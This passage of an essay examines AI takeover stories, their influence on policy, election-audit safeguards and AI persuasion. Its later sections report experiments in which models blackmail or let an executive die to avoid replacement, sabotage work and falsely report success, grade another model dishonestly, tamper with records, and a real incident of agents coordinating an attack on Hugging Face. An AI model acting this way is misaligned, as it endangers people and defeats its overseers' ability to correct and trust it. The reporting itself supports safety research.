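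A few students found the films so relentlessly negative that they became more favourable to AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. The researchers also suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film. A handful of interviews can't show how common the boomerang effect is, but it could partly explain why surveys find such small average effects, because people who become more favourable to AI would offset those who become more afraid.

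By the second round of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or similar systems, and relied less on films when describing what they expected. They talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought the new systems made science fiction look more plausible, while others thought they showed how much it exaggerated. The two rounds involved different students, and much else happened in those years, so ChatGPT may not fully explain the change. In 2013, Bruckenberger and colleagues similarly found that people who met a real robot adjusted the hopes and fears they had taken from films.

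Earlier British research on other technologies also found that people used fiction knowingly. For a study published in 2008, Hughes and Kitzinger ran 20 focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. According to Pintér, who also worked on the Budapest interviews, people often mentioned science fiction as a joke or a criticism, and used it to illustrate views they already held.

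### Nobody in these studies watched a computer steal an election

None of these experiments, surveys or interviews tested a covert takeover story. In *The Hunger Games*, everyone knows who the tyrant is. Young and Carpenter asked about weapons, whose danger is obvious. The bad futures that Vicsek and Pinter describe include uprisings, machine dictatorship, human uselessness and loneliness, but not secretly altered vote counts. Pintér reviewed English-language research published up to 2025 and concluded that experiments on the effects of AI fiction are scarce and long-term studies are missing.

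Some of the findings probably carry over. Most viewers of "Prophets" will presumably treat it as an exaggeration with some truth in it. But the seven- or eight-point effect from *The Hunger Games* is a poor estimate of how much "Prophets" makes people believe in rigged elections, because that effect was on approval of violence. Jones and Paris found no effect on trust in politicians, which is closer to the subject.

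Stories of covert takeover might also affect viewers differently. The Budapest students could place a robot dictatorship a century or two away, but computers already count votes, so a viewer has less reason to see a rigged count as a distant problem. A covert plot also offers an explanation for why there is no evidence of it. Simon Lee has no proof left at the end, yet the audience knows he was right. Someone who applied that lesson to a real election would be very hard to reassure. However, far fewer people know this plot than know *The Terminator*, so it is unlikely to have become a common template. These are guesses that the existing studies can't settle.

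A simple experiment could test this. Researchers could show one group "Prophets", a second group an episode without an election, and a third group a story in which a human hacker alters the vote count. The third group is needed because a viewer might start to distrust elections without becoming more afraid of AI. Researchers should ask participants how likely they think such a fraud is, whether they trust the last election and whether they want paper ballots, then ask again a month later.

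An experiment testing whether such stories change beliefs about AI would need a fairly large sample. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, it would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point difference. The largest group in Jones and Paris's experiments had 166.

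## Do they change what officials and AI researchers believe?

A film that impresses one president could change a policy, even if its effect on most viewers is so small that an experiment would need hundreds of them to detect it. Journalists have credited films with influencing two American presidents in this way. Each president watched a film about a dangerous computer while at Camp David, the presidential retreat, and later signed a document on a related subject.

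### Biden and the Entity

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results with the government, and directed federal agencies to write testing standards and guidance on labelling AI-generated content. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in the Associated Press article *Biden signing new AI order* that Biden had relaxed one weekend by watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which an AI sinks a submarine, with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. Reed told them that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

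Two days later, *Fortune* ran an article by Hagy and Jones (2023), *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, in which the "key factor" was the film. Below the headline, Hagy and Jones are more cautious, claiming that the film helped to inspire the order, but also that the order was months in the making and that it was unclear when Biden had watched the film.

Reed's remark implies that Biden was already worried, and Boak and O'Brien give plenty of reasons why he would have been. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard voice cloning, which can turn three seconds of someone's speech into an invented conversation. His science advisers focused on AI at two meetings, and his Cabinet discussed it at two of its own. In June, before the film opened on 12 July, he met civil society groups in a San Francisco hotel and told them to take as long as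 they needed.

Parts of the order resemble the plot. The Entity imitates a man's voice, and the order deals with fake audio. But Boak and O'Brien trace Biden's interest in labelling to the fakes he had seen and heard, and to his fear that swindlers would phone older people in the voice of someone they loved. The order's definition of a powerful model also includes one that could evade human control through deception, which fits the Entity. But AI researchers had been writing about that danger for years, and the officials who drafted the definition could have taken it from them.

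Nobody seems to have produced evidence that the film caused the order, which would mean showing that the order would have been weaker, later or never issued if Biden had not watched it. The film may well have made him more anxious, or given him and Reed a convenient example. It also gave Reed a good story to tell a reporter, and people repeat stories about Tom Cruise more often than stories about the Cabinet.

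### Reagan and *WarGames*

The case of Ronald Reagan is stronger. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager trying to break into a games company's computer reaches a military supercomputer by mistake. He starts what he thinks is a game, and the machine nearly begins a real nuclear war. Reagan watched the film the weekend it came out, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018).

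On 8 June 1983, Reagan met his defence advisers at the White House. According to MEL Magazine's oral history of *WarGames*, he put down his index cards and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he told them the plot at length while they tried not to smirk. Fred Kaplan (2016), a journalist who has written a history of cyber war, reports that Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him, "the problem is much worse than you think." Memos and studies followed, and fifteen months after asking the question Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on computer security.

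Unlike Reed's remark, this account has a specific question, a named official who went to find the answer, and a series of documents leading to a policy. Vessey probably would not have looked into the matter that week if Reagan had watched a different film.

But Vessey could answer so quickly because some people in the government already knew about the problem. Kaplan points out that insiders had worried about it for over a decade, and that the computer scientist Willis Ware had written a paper on it in 1967. The film's screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had consulted Ware, who told them their plot was plausible. An expert's correct warning therefore took sixteen years to reach a president, and it reached him through the film. This makes it hard to treat the film as an alternative to expert advice, because it partly conveyed that advice.

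The directive, The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), doesn't mention the film. It justifies the new policy by the growth of computing and the ability of foreign nations, terrorists and criminals to exploit government systems. It replaces an earlier directive, PD-24, and continues some programmes begun under it. The CIA's online archive holds an unsigned version with a catalogue date of 1 September 1983, twelve weeks after Reagan's question. If that date is right, officials either wrote the twelve-page policy quickly or had already drafted some of it. The film probably hastened work on the subject, but it's impossible to tell how much later the directive would have come without it.

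*WarGames* is one of the best-documented cases of an AI film influencing a government, but it doesn't show that anybody became more worried about AI. Reagan wanted to know whether "someone" could break into military computers, and the directive is about people who do that. It doesn't mention a computer starting a war by itself. A writer who had watched hundreds of films with Reagan said in The Washington Times (2018) that *WarGames* was the only one he ever knew to affect Reagan's thinking as president. The writer recommended it to Donald Trump before Trump met the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un, so he was presumably thinking of accidental nuclear war rather than AI takeover.

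The later effects were uneven. New America reports that members of Congress watched clips of *WarGames* in hearings on an anti-hacking law, an early form of today's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The directive had put the National Security Agency in charge of protecting government computers, but in 1987 Congress gave responsibility for unclassified civilian systems to a different agency. According to the Kirkus review of Kaplan's book, the issue then "basically vanished for a decade".

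According to New America, science fiction had an even bigger influence on Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space, which critics called "Star Wars". The novelists Jerry Pournelle and Larry Niven led a council of writers and aerospace experts that sent Reagan reports, and he used some of their language in the speech announcing the plan. This looks more like successful lobbying by novelists than the effect of a story. Other novelists criticised the plan, including Isaac Asimov, who wrote about Multivac, and Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote about HAL.

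### From a manifesto to a regulation

Most ideas about AI probably reach officials less directly, through advisers, lobbyists, newspapers and documents by other officials. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) study this slower route in *The Stories We Govern By*. They use the term "sociotechnical imaginary", which the scholar Sheila Jasanoff developed for a shared public vision of the future that science and technology could bring. An imaginary can work a bit like a story, even without a plot or characters, because it gives people an idea of where events are heading and who should step in.

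Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three texts. One was by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Another was a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks technology can solve any material problem and regards regulation as an obstacle. The third was by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which is concerned with how AI harms marginalised people. Although the three disagree about nearly everything, Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its preferred remedy. Fiction comes up mostly when Andreessen insults cautious people by associating them with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*.

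Oldenburg and Papyshev find similar assumptions in government policy. Biden's order, for example, applied its reporting rules to models whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. They think this treats the danger of AI as simply growing with computing power and neglects how people use the systems. They make a related complaint about the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI into categories of risk in advance.

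This is a fair account of what the documents have in common, but the similarities don't show influence. The MIRI text dates from 2025, so it can't have shaped a 2023 order, although MIRI had been making much the same argument for many years. The threshold also has a more ordinary explanation, since regulators need something they can measure before a company releases a model, and computing power is easy to count. "Determinism" also seems the wrong word for a warning that disaster will come unless people act, because such a warning implies that people can prevent it.

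Oldenburg and Papyshev write that it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers, and suggest that future researchers interview the people involved. Until someone does, the claim that takeover stories shape AI policy rests mainly on resemblances between the two and a few anecdotes about presidents.

### What AI researchers read

There is slightly more evidence about researchers. For a pilot study, *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading. They identified six areas in which literature played a part: choosing a research focus, choosing a career, forming communities, communicating science, thinking about ethics, and imagining how society might change.

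*Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) gives mostly modest examples of fiction influencing researchers. One researcher said William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* hadn't given his team its ideas, but had made them want a cooler interface. Another went into robotics largely because of Asimov's robot stories and wanted to be a real Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist in those stories. A third thought Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of human behaviour. One research centre had named two common areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a hint that she ought to read them.

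Dillon concludes that claims of direct influence are rarely true, or at least rarely as simple as people make them. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a magazine, not in a story as people often say. A space elevator in one of his novels did inspire the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who spent six months trying and failing to design one with other scientists.

Twenty people are too few to represent a profession, and people who don't read novels may be less likely to agree to an hour-long interview about them. The interviews also depend on people knowing what influenced them. Still, they suggest that fiction affects which careers people choose and what they talk about at work more than it affects their technical conclusions. For example, an admirer of Asimov's character Susan Calvin might go on to work on robots that people can trust. That would be an important influence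 even if she found all of Asimov's plots implausible.

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020. The academics' fields ranged from computing and engineering to literature and education, and all worked on AI or its future. The researchers asked them which stories about AI dominate public discussion and which are missing.

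The participants mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other fictional example, followed by HAL. They complained that stories present AI as either a cure for everything or a menace, and they wanted more about its ordinary uses, such as sorting the post. Almost all thought superintelligence belonged more to fiction than to reality. They held this view in 2020, before ChatGPT, and some may have changed their minds since.

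Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied experts' beliefs about the dominant stories, not the stories themselves. The interviews are therefore little evidence of whether the stories had influenced the experts. People tend to think the media affect others more than themselves (the third-person effect), and experts have more reason than most to think so. Neither this study nor Dillon's measured how likely participants thought an AI takeover was, so neither can show whether researchers who read more fiction think a takeover is more likely.

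One participant said that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, who both write about the dangers of advanced AI, include "wonderful stories" in their nonfiction books. According to the participant, this makes the subject easy to discuss but doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a tale about a company that secretly uses an AI to make money, build a media empire and win political power around the world. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes an AI takeover with a phase of "covert preparation", when the AI hides its aims until it is strong enough to act. Researchers who have never seen "Prophets" may well know these two stories.

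### Films are not evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is among the best-known people warning of an AI takeover, is also a stern critic of using films to argue that one is coming. In "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007), he complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people responded first by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

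He objected that these people used films as though they were cases from history, though he didn't suppose they thought the films had happened. This is *generalising from fictional evidence*, or treating events in an invented story as observations of the world. Someone who studies a hundred real elections learns something about how elections go wrong, but watching a hundred fictional ones teaches them what scriptwriters find exciting, because the writers chose every event.

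A writer also has to be more definite than a forecaster. A forecaster can assign probabilities to an AI being friendly, hostile or indifferent, but a television writer has to choose what Samaritan does next. A film can also distort a discussion among people who reject it, since they may spend an hour on a topic it raised, such as why robots wouldn't have red eyes.

It is still not a mistake to get a question from a film. Reagan did so, and then asked General Vessey whether what it showed could happen. If he had used the film as evidence instead of asking Vessey, he would have been generalising from fictional evidence.

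Bostrom had described a related problem, which he called *good-story bias*, in a 2002 paper on human extinction. He argued that people hear about the future largely through films and novels, so futures that would make a good film seem familiar, and people mistake this familiarity for likelihood. He observed that hardly any films show humanity suddenly dying out without warning, because that would not be entertaining, although it may be more probable than a war in which heroes beat an army of robots.

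This bias should make covert takeover stories feel more convincing, since they have a secret, a murder and a clever villain. That doesn't mean the events are unlikely, and both Bostrom and Yudkowsky think an AI takeover is a serious risk. Someone who dismisses the idea because it sounds like a film is making the same mistake in reverse, by treating a resemblance to fiction as evidence that a takeover is impossible.

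### Five steps at 50% each

Adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. Suppose a plot has five steps: election officials let an AI system count the votes, the system has an aim they don't know about, it alters the totals, no audit catches the change, and the one person who notices can't persuade anybody. If each step has a 50% chance, independent of the others, the whole plot has about a 3% chance.

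| Steps in the story | Chance that all of them happen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 6.25% |
| 5 | about 3% |

The whole story is one-sixteenth as likely as any single step in it, but it will probably feel more convincing than a bare statement that a computer might alter an election, because each event seems to explain the next.

Experts make this mistake too. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chance of events in the following year. Some were asked how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. Others were asked how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the people asked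 about both gave a probability about three times as high. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by giving a reason for it.

However, the 3% depends heavily on the steps being independent, and in a takeover they probably wouldn't be. A system that can secretly alter the totals is also likely to be good at getting past an audit. If the first step has a 50% chance, and each later step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 20% chance.

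The calculation also covers only one story. If ten such stories each had a 3% chance of happening, and no two could both happen, the chance that one of them would happen would be 30%. So a person can sensibly think that the plot of "Prophets" is absurdly unlikely but that some kind of AI takeover is not.

Splitting an event into many steps can make anything look improbable. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky later used the forecast as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people list many stages and give each too low a probability. They often do this because they forget that a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than they thought.

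### *AI 2027* and the case for detailed scenarios

Some AI researchers deliberately write detailed stories, even though detail may mislead people. The best-known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as it uses AI to speed up its own research. One of the company's systems, Agent-4, does its job while hiding aims its developers didn't intend, and starts to design a successor that will be loyal to it. In one of the story's two endings, the company slows down and people keep control. In the other, the company carries on, officials come to trust the successor, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

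The second ending has all four parts of a covert takeover story, including dependence on the machine and a long period when everything looks like ordinary work. So Yudkowsky's objection might seem to apply to it as much as to *Eagle Eye*.

The writers reply that a detailed forecast is easier to criticise than a vague claim that AI "could become dangerous within a few years", because readers can look for errors in the month, the cause and the quantity of computing power it gives. They published their forecasts of computing power, timing and AI goals alongside the narrative. In June 2025, a pseudonymous critic called titotal examined the timing model and found that, in one version, entering an absurdly low figure for what AI could already do hardly changed the predicted date. Lifland conceded some of the criticisms and revised the model.

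If a reviewer proved that Samaritan couldn't have rigged the vote the way it does in "Prophets", the episode would be no worse as television, and its writers wouldn't need to correct it. That seems to be the difference between a scenario and fiction. Both consist of invented events, but scenario writers claim that the events are reasonably likely, give reasons that don't depend on the plot, and have to change their minds if those reasons turn out to be bad. Fiction writers may do a great deal of research, as the *WarGames* screenwriters did, but they are free to ignore it for the sake of a better ending.

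The reply is good, but it works best for the few people who read the technical appendices. For everyone else, *AI 2027* is a gripping story with a date in the title. Several of its writers thought the events would probably take longer, and said so, but a range of dates is much harder to remember than "2027". Even if every step in the story were individually likely, the chance of the whole sequence happening as written would be tiny, so it is best read as an example of how things could go.

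JD Vance, the US vice president, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In *AI 2027*, fear of losing to China is the main reason the Americans keep using a system they have cause to distrust. But Vance may have got the idea elsewhere, since people in Washington had been making that argument for years.

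## How much of the plot matches what is known about elections and AI systems?

People can check the claims in covert takeover stories one at a time, even though the stories aren't forecasts. The first claim is that a computer could secretly alter a vote count. Election officials have spent decades trying to stop people from doing this, and most of their precautions would work equally well against a machine.

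### One state, many counts

In "Prophets", Samaritan changes the result of a statewide election as though it were a figure in a single file. No such file exists. Roughly 10,000 local authorities run elections in the United States, and a statewide total is the sum of what they report. If a cheat changed only the total, it would no longer match the local figures, which anyone can add up. To avoid that, the cheat would have to alter many local counts, under the eyes of different officials and party observers. (In British parliamentary elections, people count the ballots by hand, so there is no counting program to alter.)

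Counting votes in many separate places only partly protects the count, because a few companies supply most of the machines, and one flaw could affect hundreds of counties. In September 2026, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published an election plan warning that local election offices often struggle with basic security, partly because of outdated certification rules, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (2026). *How Secure Are US Elections?* (Townsend, 2026) also lists unpatched voting machines among the weaknesses.

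Paper records offer better protection. In 1988, Dugger worried that officials could not tell whether a vote-counting program was rigged, because companies kept their programs secret. Experts have since found a way to make that secrecy matter less. According to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, voluntary federal guidelines call for new voting systems to be "software independent", which means that an undetected fault in the software can't cause an undetectable change in the result. In practice, this requires a paper record that the voter has seen and that people later read without relying on the computer.

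### What 600 ballots can show

A *risk-limiting audit* is a check of randomly drawn paper ballots that has a known minimum chance of correcting a wrong election result. The *risk limit* is the greatest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported winner lost. With a risk limit of 5%, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong result. People often misread a 5% risk limit as a 5% chance that the result is wrong.

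Suppose a computer reports that Smith beat Jones by 55% to 45%. Officials draw ballots at random, read them by eye and keep a score that starts at 1. Each ballot for Smith multiplies the score by 1.1, because drawing one is 1.1 times as likely if Smith has 55% of the vote as in a tie. Each ballot for Jones multiplies it by 0.9, because drawing one is 0.9 times as likely if Jones has 45% as in a tie. The audit can stop when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit of 0.05.

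If the report is right, a typical sample of 600 ballots will include 330 for Smith and 270 for Jones, which brings the score to about 20.2. If the candidates really tied, each ballot is as likely to raise the score by a tenth as to lower it by the same fraction. The average score therefore stays at 1, which means the score can reach 20 at most one time in 20. If Jones really won by 55% to 45% and the computer swapped the totals, a typical sample of 600 ballots will bring the score down to about one ten-thousandth. The officials would then count all the ballots by hand and discover that Jones had won.

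*Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for the average number of ballots that this kind of audit needs. It is about 2 × ln(1/*r*) / *m*², where *r* is the risk limit, *m* is the winner's margin as a fraction of the vote, and ln is the natural logarithm. For a risk limit of 0.05 and a margin of 0.10, the average is about 599 ballots. A first sample of that size will be enough only a little more than half the time. Officials who want a 90% chance of finishing in one round need two to four times as many ballots.

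The size of the electorate does not appear in the formula. In simulations by Ottoboni and colleagues, officials checking a ten-point margin had a 90% chance of finishing in one round with 2% of 100,000 ballots, 0.2% of a million or 0.02% of ten million. Each of these is 2,000 ballots. The margin makes far more difference, because the formula squares it:

| Reported result | Average number of ballots, at a 5% risk limit |
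|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | about 150 |
| 55% to 45% | about 600 |
| 52.5% to 47.5% | about 2,400 |
| 50.5% to 49.5% | about 60,000 |

The 2016 presidential election shows the same contrast. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) calculates that, for a 90% chance of finishing in one round, the standard audit method would have needed 181 ballots in Alabama, where the margin was nearly 29 points, and about 96,600 in Florida, where it was just over one point. The paper's own method roughly halves both numbers.

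Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026. It covered a US Senate race that James Talarico had won by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). For a 12-point margin and a 5% risk limit, the formula gives a sample of about 420 ballots.

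Officials in Texas rolled ten-sided dice on a livestream to choose which ballots to check, and Pennsylvania did much the same that month. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026) describes ten employees taking turns rolling the dice to produce a 20-digit number that determined which batches of ballots counties would count by hand. Samaritan can get into telephone networks and cameras, but it would have trouble predicting dice rolls. This matters because a cheat who knew in advance which ballots officials would check could leave those alone and alter the count of the others.

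### Where nobody would notice

The United States has no national auditing standard, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Audits Across the United States* (2025). Seven states require a risk-limiting audit, and 36 require an older kind of audit, which typically checks a fixed share of the ballots or machines no matter how close the race was. Louisiana is the only state that still uses electronic voting machines with no paper trail, so nobody there could check a false total from those machines against a paper record.

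The audits also leave many races out. Pennsylvania's dice-drawn audit in 2026 covered only the governor's race, the one contested statewide race on the ballot, although counties must separately recount a sample of 2% of their ballots or 2,000, whichever is fewer. *New report faults post-election audits in swing states*, on the advocacy site CTVotersCount, reports the claim that what Georgia, Pennsylvania and Nevada call risk-limiting audits don't meet the requirements for one. A machine trying to install obedient officials around the country would do better to rig small races, which get less scrutiny.

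A paper record is also useful only if it shows what the voter chose. Georgia's touch-screen machines print the voter's choices on a ballot in both words and a QR code. Scanners count the votes from the code, which voters can't read. A rigged machine could print the right name beside the wrong code, though an auditor who read the words would catch this.

A machine that also printed the wrong name would be harder to catch, because an audit of the printed ballots would confirm the false result. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, 2020) describes a mock election in which machines secretly changed one choice on every printed ballot. When nobody prompted the voters to check, only 40% looked over their ballots and under 7% told a poll worker that something was wrong.

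Georgia's own audit in 2026 was partly reassuring. It found 204 discrepancies in 4.2 million ballots, or about one in 20,000, and almost all involved hand-marked ballots, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). But the discrepancies were in images of ballots, which suggests that the auditors relied partly on a second computer system. Georgia plans to replace its machines before the 2028 elections.

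Kansas had a harder test that month, with three close statewide races. The margin in one was 5,600 votes out of about 1.1 million. Audits changed fewer than 100 votes across all three. In KSAL's *November Election Certified Following Audits*, the state's elections director blamed every discrepancy on voters who marked their ballots oddly, for instance by circling a name.

An audit of the count cannot detect people who never got to vote. CISA reports that attackers have tried to break into voter registration databases in all 50 states, and have succeeded in at least 20 over the past decade. An attacker who deleted the right names could keep thousands of people from voting, or at least send them home to look for documents, and every ballot cast would still be genuine. An audit would also miss votes lost because someone blocked a campaign's reminder calls. But voters tend to complain when they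 are missing from the register, so the deletions would be hard to keep secret.

There is no evidence that Russia altered any votes in 2016, though it probed all 50 state systems and compromised some in Illinois, according to Salon's *The next election could be less secure* (2026). The article's greater concern is that in 2025 the Trump administration stopped funding the centre through which local officials shared warnings about attacks. By mid-May 2026, there was also no public sign that the military and intelligence task force that had worked on every federal election since 2018 was active.

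Secretly altering a vote count is technically possible, and in a few places it might go unnoticed. But an attempt to reverse a ten-point result would almost certainly fail in a state with paper ballots and a proper audit.

### Changing voters' minds

A machine that can't safely alter ballots might try to persuade voters instead. Persuasion isn't a crime in itself, and persuaded voters still cast valid votes.

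In experiments, AI systems are good at persuading voters. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. Trump supporters who talked to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved towards her by about four points on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by around ten points.

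*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 British adults. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive. Filling conversations with factual claims worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. An AI system trying to win an election would apparently have some reason to lie, though it could still persuade people to a considerable extent without lying.

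*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donation result is more impressive than a change in survey answers, because people gave away real money.

These results don't show that a chatbot could reliably swing an election, because people in an experiment have agreed to have the conversation and a voter at home can close the chat. Suppose a chatbot changes the vote of two in every 100 of the other candidate's supporters it talks to. To overturn a one-point defeat in an election with five million voters, it would have to win over 25,000 people, which would take 1.25 million of these conversations. A campaign would struggle to arrange that many, but a chatbot that millions of people already consult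 every day would not have to arrange them, and is probably the more serious danger. Rival campaigns can use AI too, though, and their efforts might partly cancel out.

In all these experiments, people chose what the AI should argue for, and the threats that officials describe also come from people. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that AI makes it cheaper for foreign operatives to produce and spread deceptive messages. John Cohen, a former homeland security official, argues in CBN News' *Security Expert* (2026) that some of the biggest threats to the 2026 elections did not involve changing votes. He meant faked videos, bomb threats at polling places and false claims that the result was wrong, which could let an enemy discredit an accurate count without altering it.

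### An executive runs out of air

Nobody has good evidence of an AI system secretly arranging a person's death. The closest case is a simulation by the AI company Anthropic, published in June 2025. It resembles the scene in which HAL cuts off the astronauts' life support.

Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies by giving them jobs at fictional firms, with access to the firm's email. In the most extreme scenario, an executive who plans to replace the AI system is trapped in a server room that is running out of oxygen. An automatic alarm calls the emergency services, but the AI system can cancel the call. On average, the models cancelled it about 60% of the time, according to Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none.

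In a milder scenario, the models could blackmail the executive over an affair to stop him from replacing them. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports rates for five models, which blackmailed him in 79% to 96% of runs. The blackmail stopped when the researchers removed the threat of replacement, so it wasn't random.

Anthropic rightly called the lethal set-up "extremely contrived". The researchers had deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and had supplied the victim, the motive and sole control of the alarm. The 60% therefore describes what models did under those conditions, not the chance that an AI system in a real office would let a person die, which would also depend on how often those conditions occur together. More importantly, the models did not arrange anything. They only had to cancel a call, whereas Multivac had to find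 the right boy and direct him to a lever in Washington.

The models may also have realised that the emergency was fake. They behaved better in runs where they suspected this, and Salib worries that they might behave worse when they believe a situation is real. That concern seems fair for the blackmail scenario. In the scenario with a man in an airless server room, it is less clear whether models that didn't mention any suspicion believed the situation was real.

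### The follow-up in 2026

A year later, some of the same researchers looked for less dramatic failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of misconduct by newer models from six companies in simulated workplaces. Nobody's life was at stake in these cases, but they resemble the rest of the covert plot more closely.

In one simulation, an AI agent at a fictional laboratory objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw its consent, but the people in charge overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11 of them. In one run, it secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported success. It admitted this only when the project leader asked very specific questions. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered secretly in 200 combined runs, although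 many interfered openly.

In another simulation, the researchers asked AI models to grade whether another model had followed its instructions. The other model had refused an instruction on moral grounds, so the correct grade was a bad one, but the researchers told the graders that a bad grade would be used to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade 85.6% of the time. When the researchers reversed the consequences, so that the wrong grade would train against refusals, the figure fell to 16.7%. A stricter definition of obedience also reduced it, to 6.7%.

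Together, these two results describe an agent that sabotages work and an inspector that covers for it because the inspector agrees with the agent's reasons. Lynch and colleagues raise this possibility, though no single experiment showed both behaviors. People who catch fictional computers usually have a second source of information, such as Mission Control's other copy of HAL, but a second source helps much less if it has the same sympathies as the first.

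In a third simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to expose a misleading safety claim after its managers told it to drop the matter. When it found it could not contact outsiders, it gave a hesitant junior employee the evidence and helped her word a public question. ARIIA in *Eagle Eye* also works through people, but it deceives and threatens them. Claude, by contrast, warned the employee of the risk that she might lose her job, and she knew what she was doing.

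The fourth kind of failure was obedience. A company founder asked the models to help him hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. A machine that obeys a dishonest person would make a less dramatic film, but the danger is just as real.

Lynch and colleagues caution that they adjusted the scenarios until they found failures, so none of these rates show which company's models are safest or how often such failures happen at work. In 12 of the 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro generated text saying that it might be in a test. Anthropic has reported much less misbehaviour on its original blackmail tests since 2025, but when researchers suppressed one newer model's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. At least some of the improvement may therefore depend on the model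 recognising the test.

They also cite one incident outside a laboratory. After a volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent openly published a personal attack on him, under its own byline, to make him change his mind.

### Seven hundred agents

Fictional computers tend to be one mind with one plan. The most serious known incident of 2026 involved a crowd.

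In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at cyber attacks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief Independent Investigation of Agents' Behavior, Reasoning and Collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

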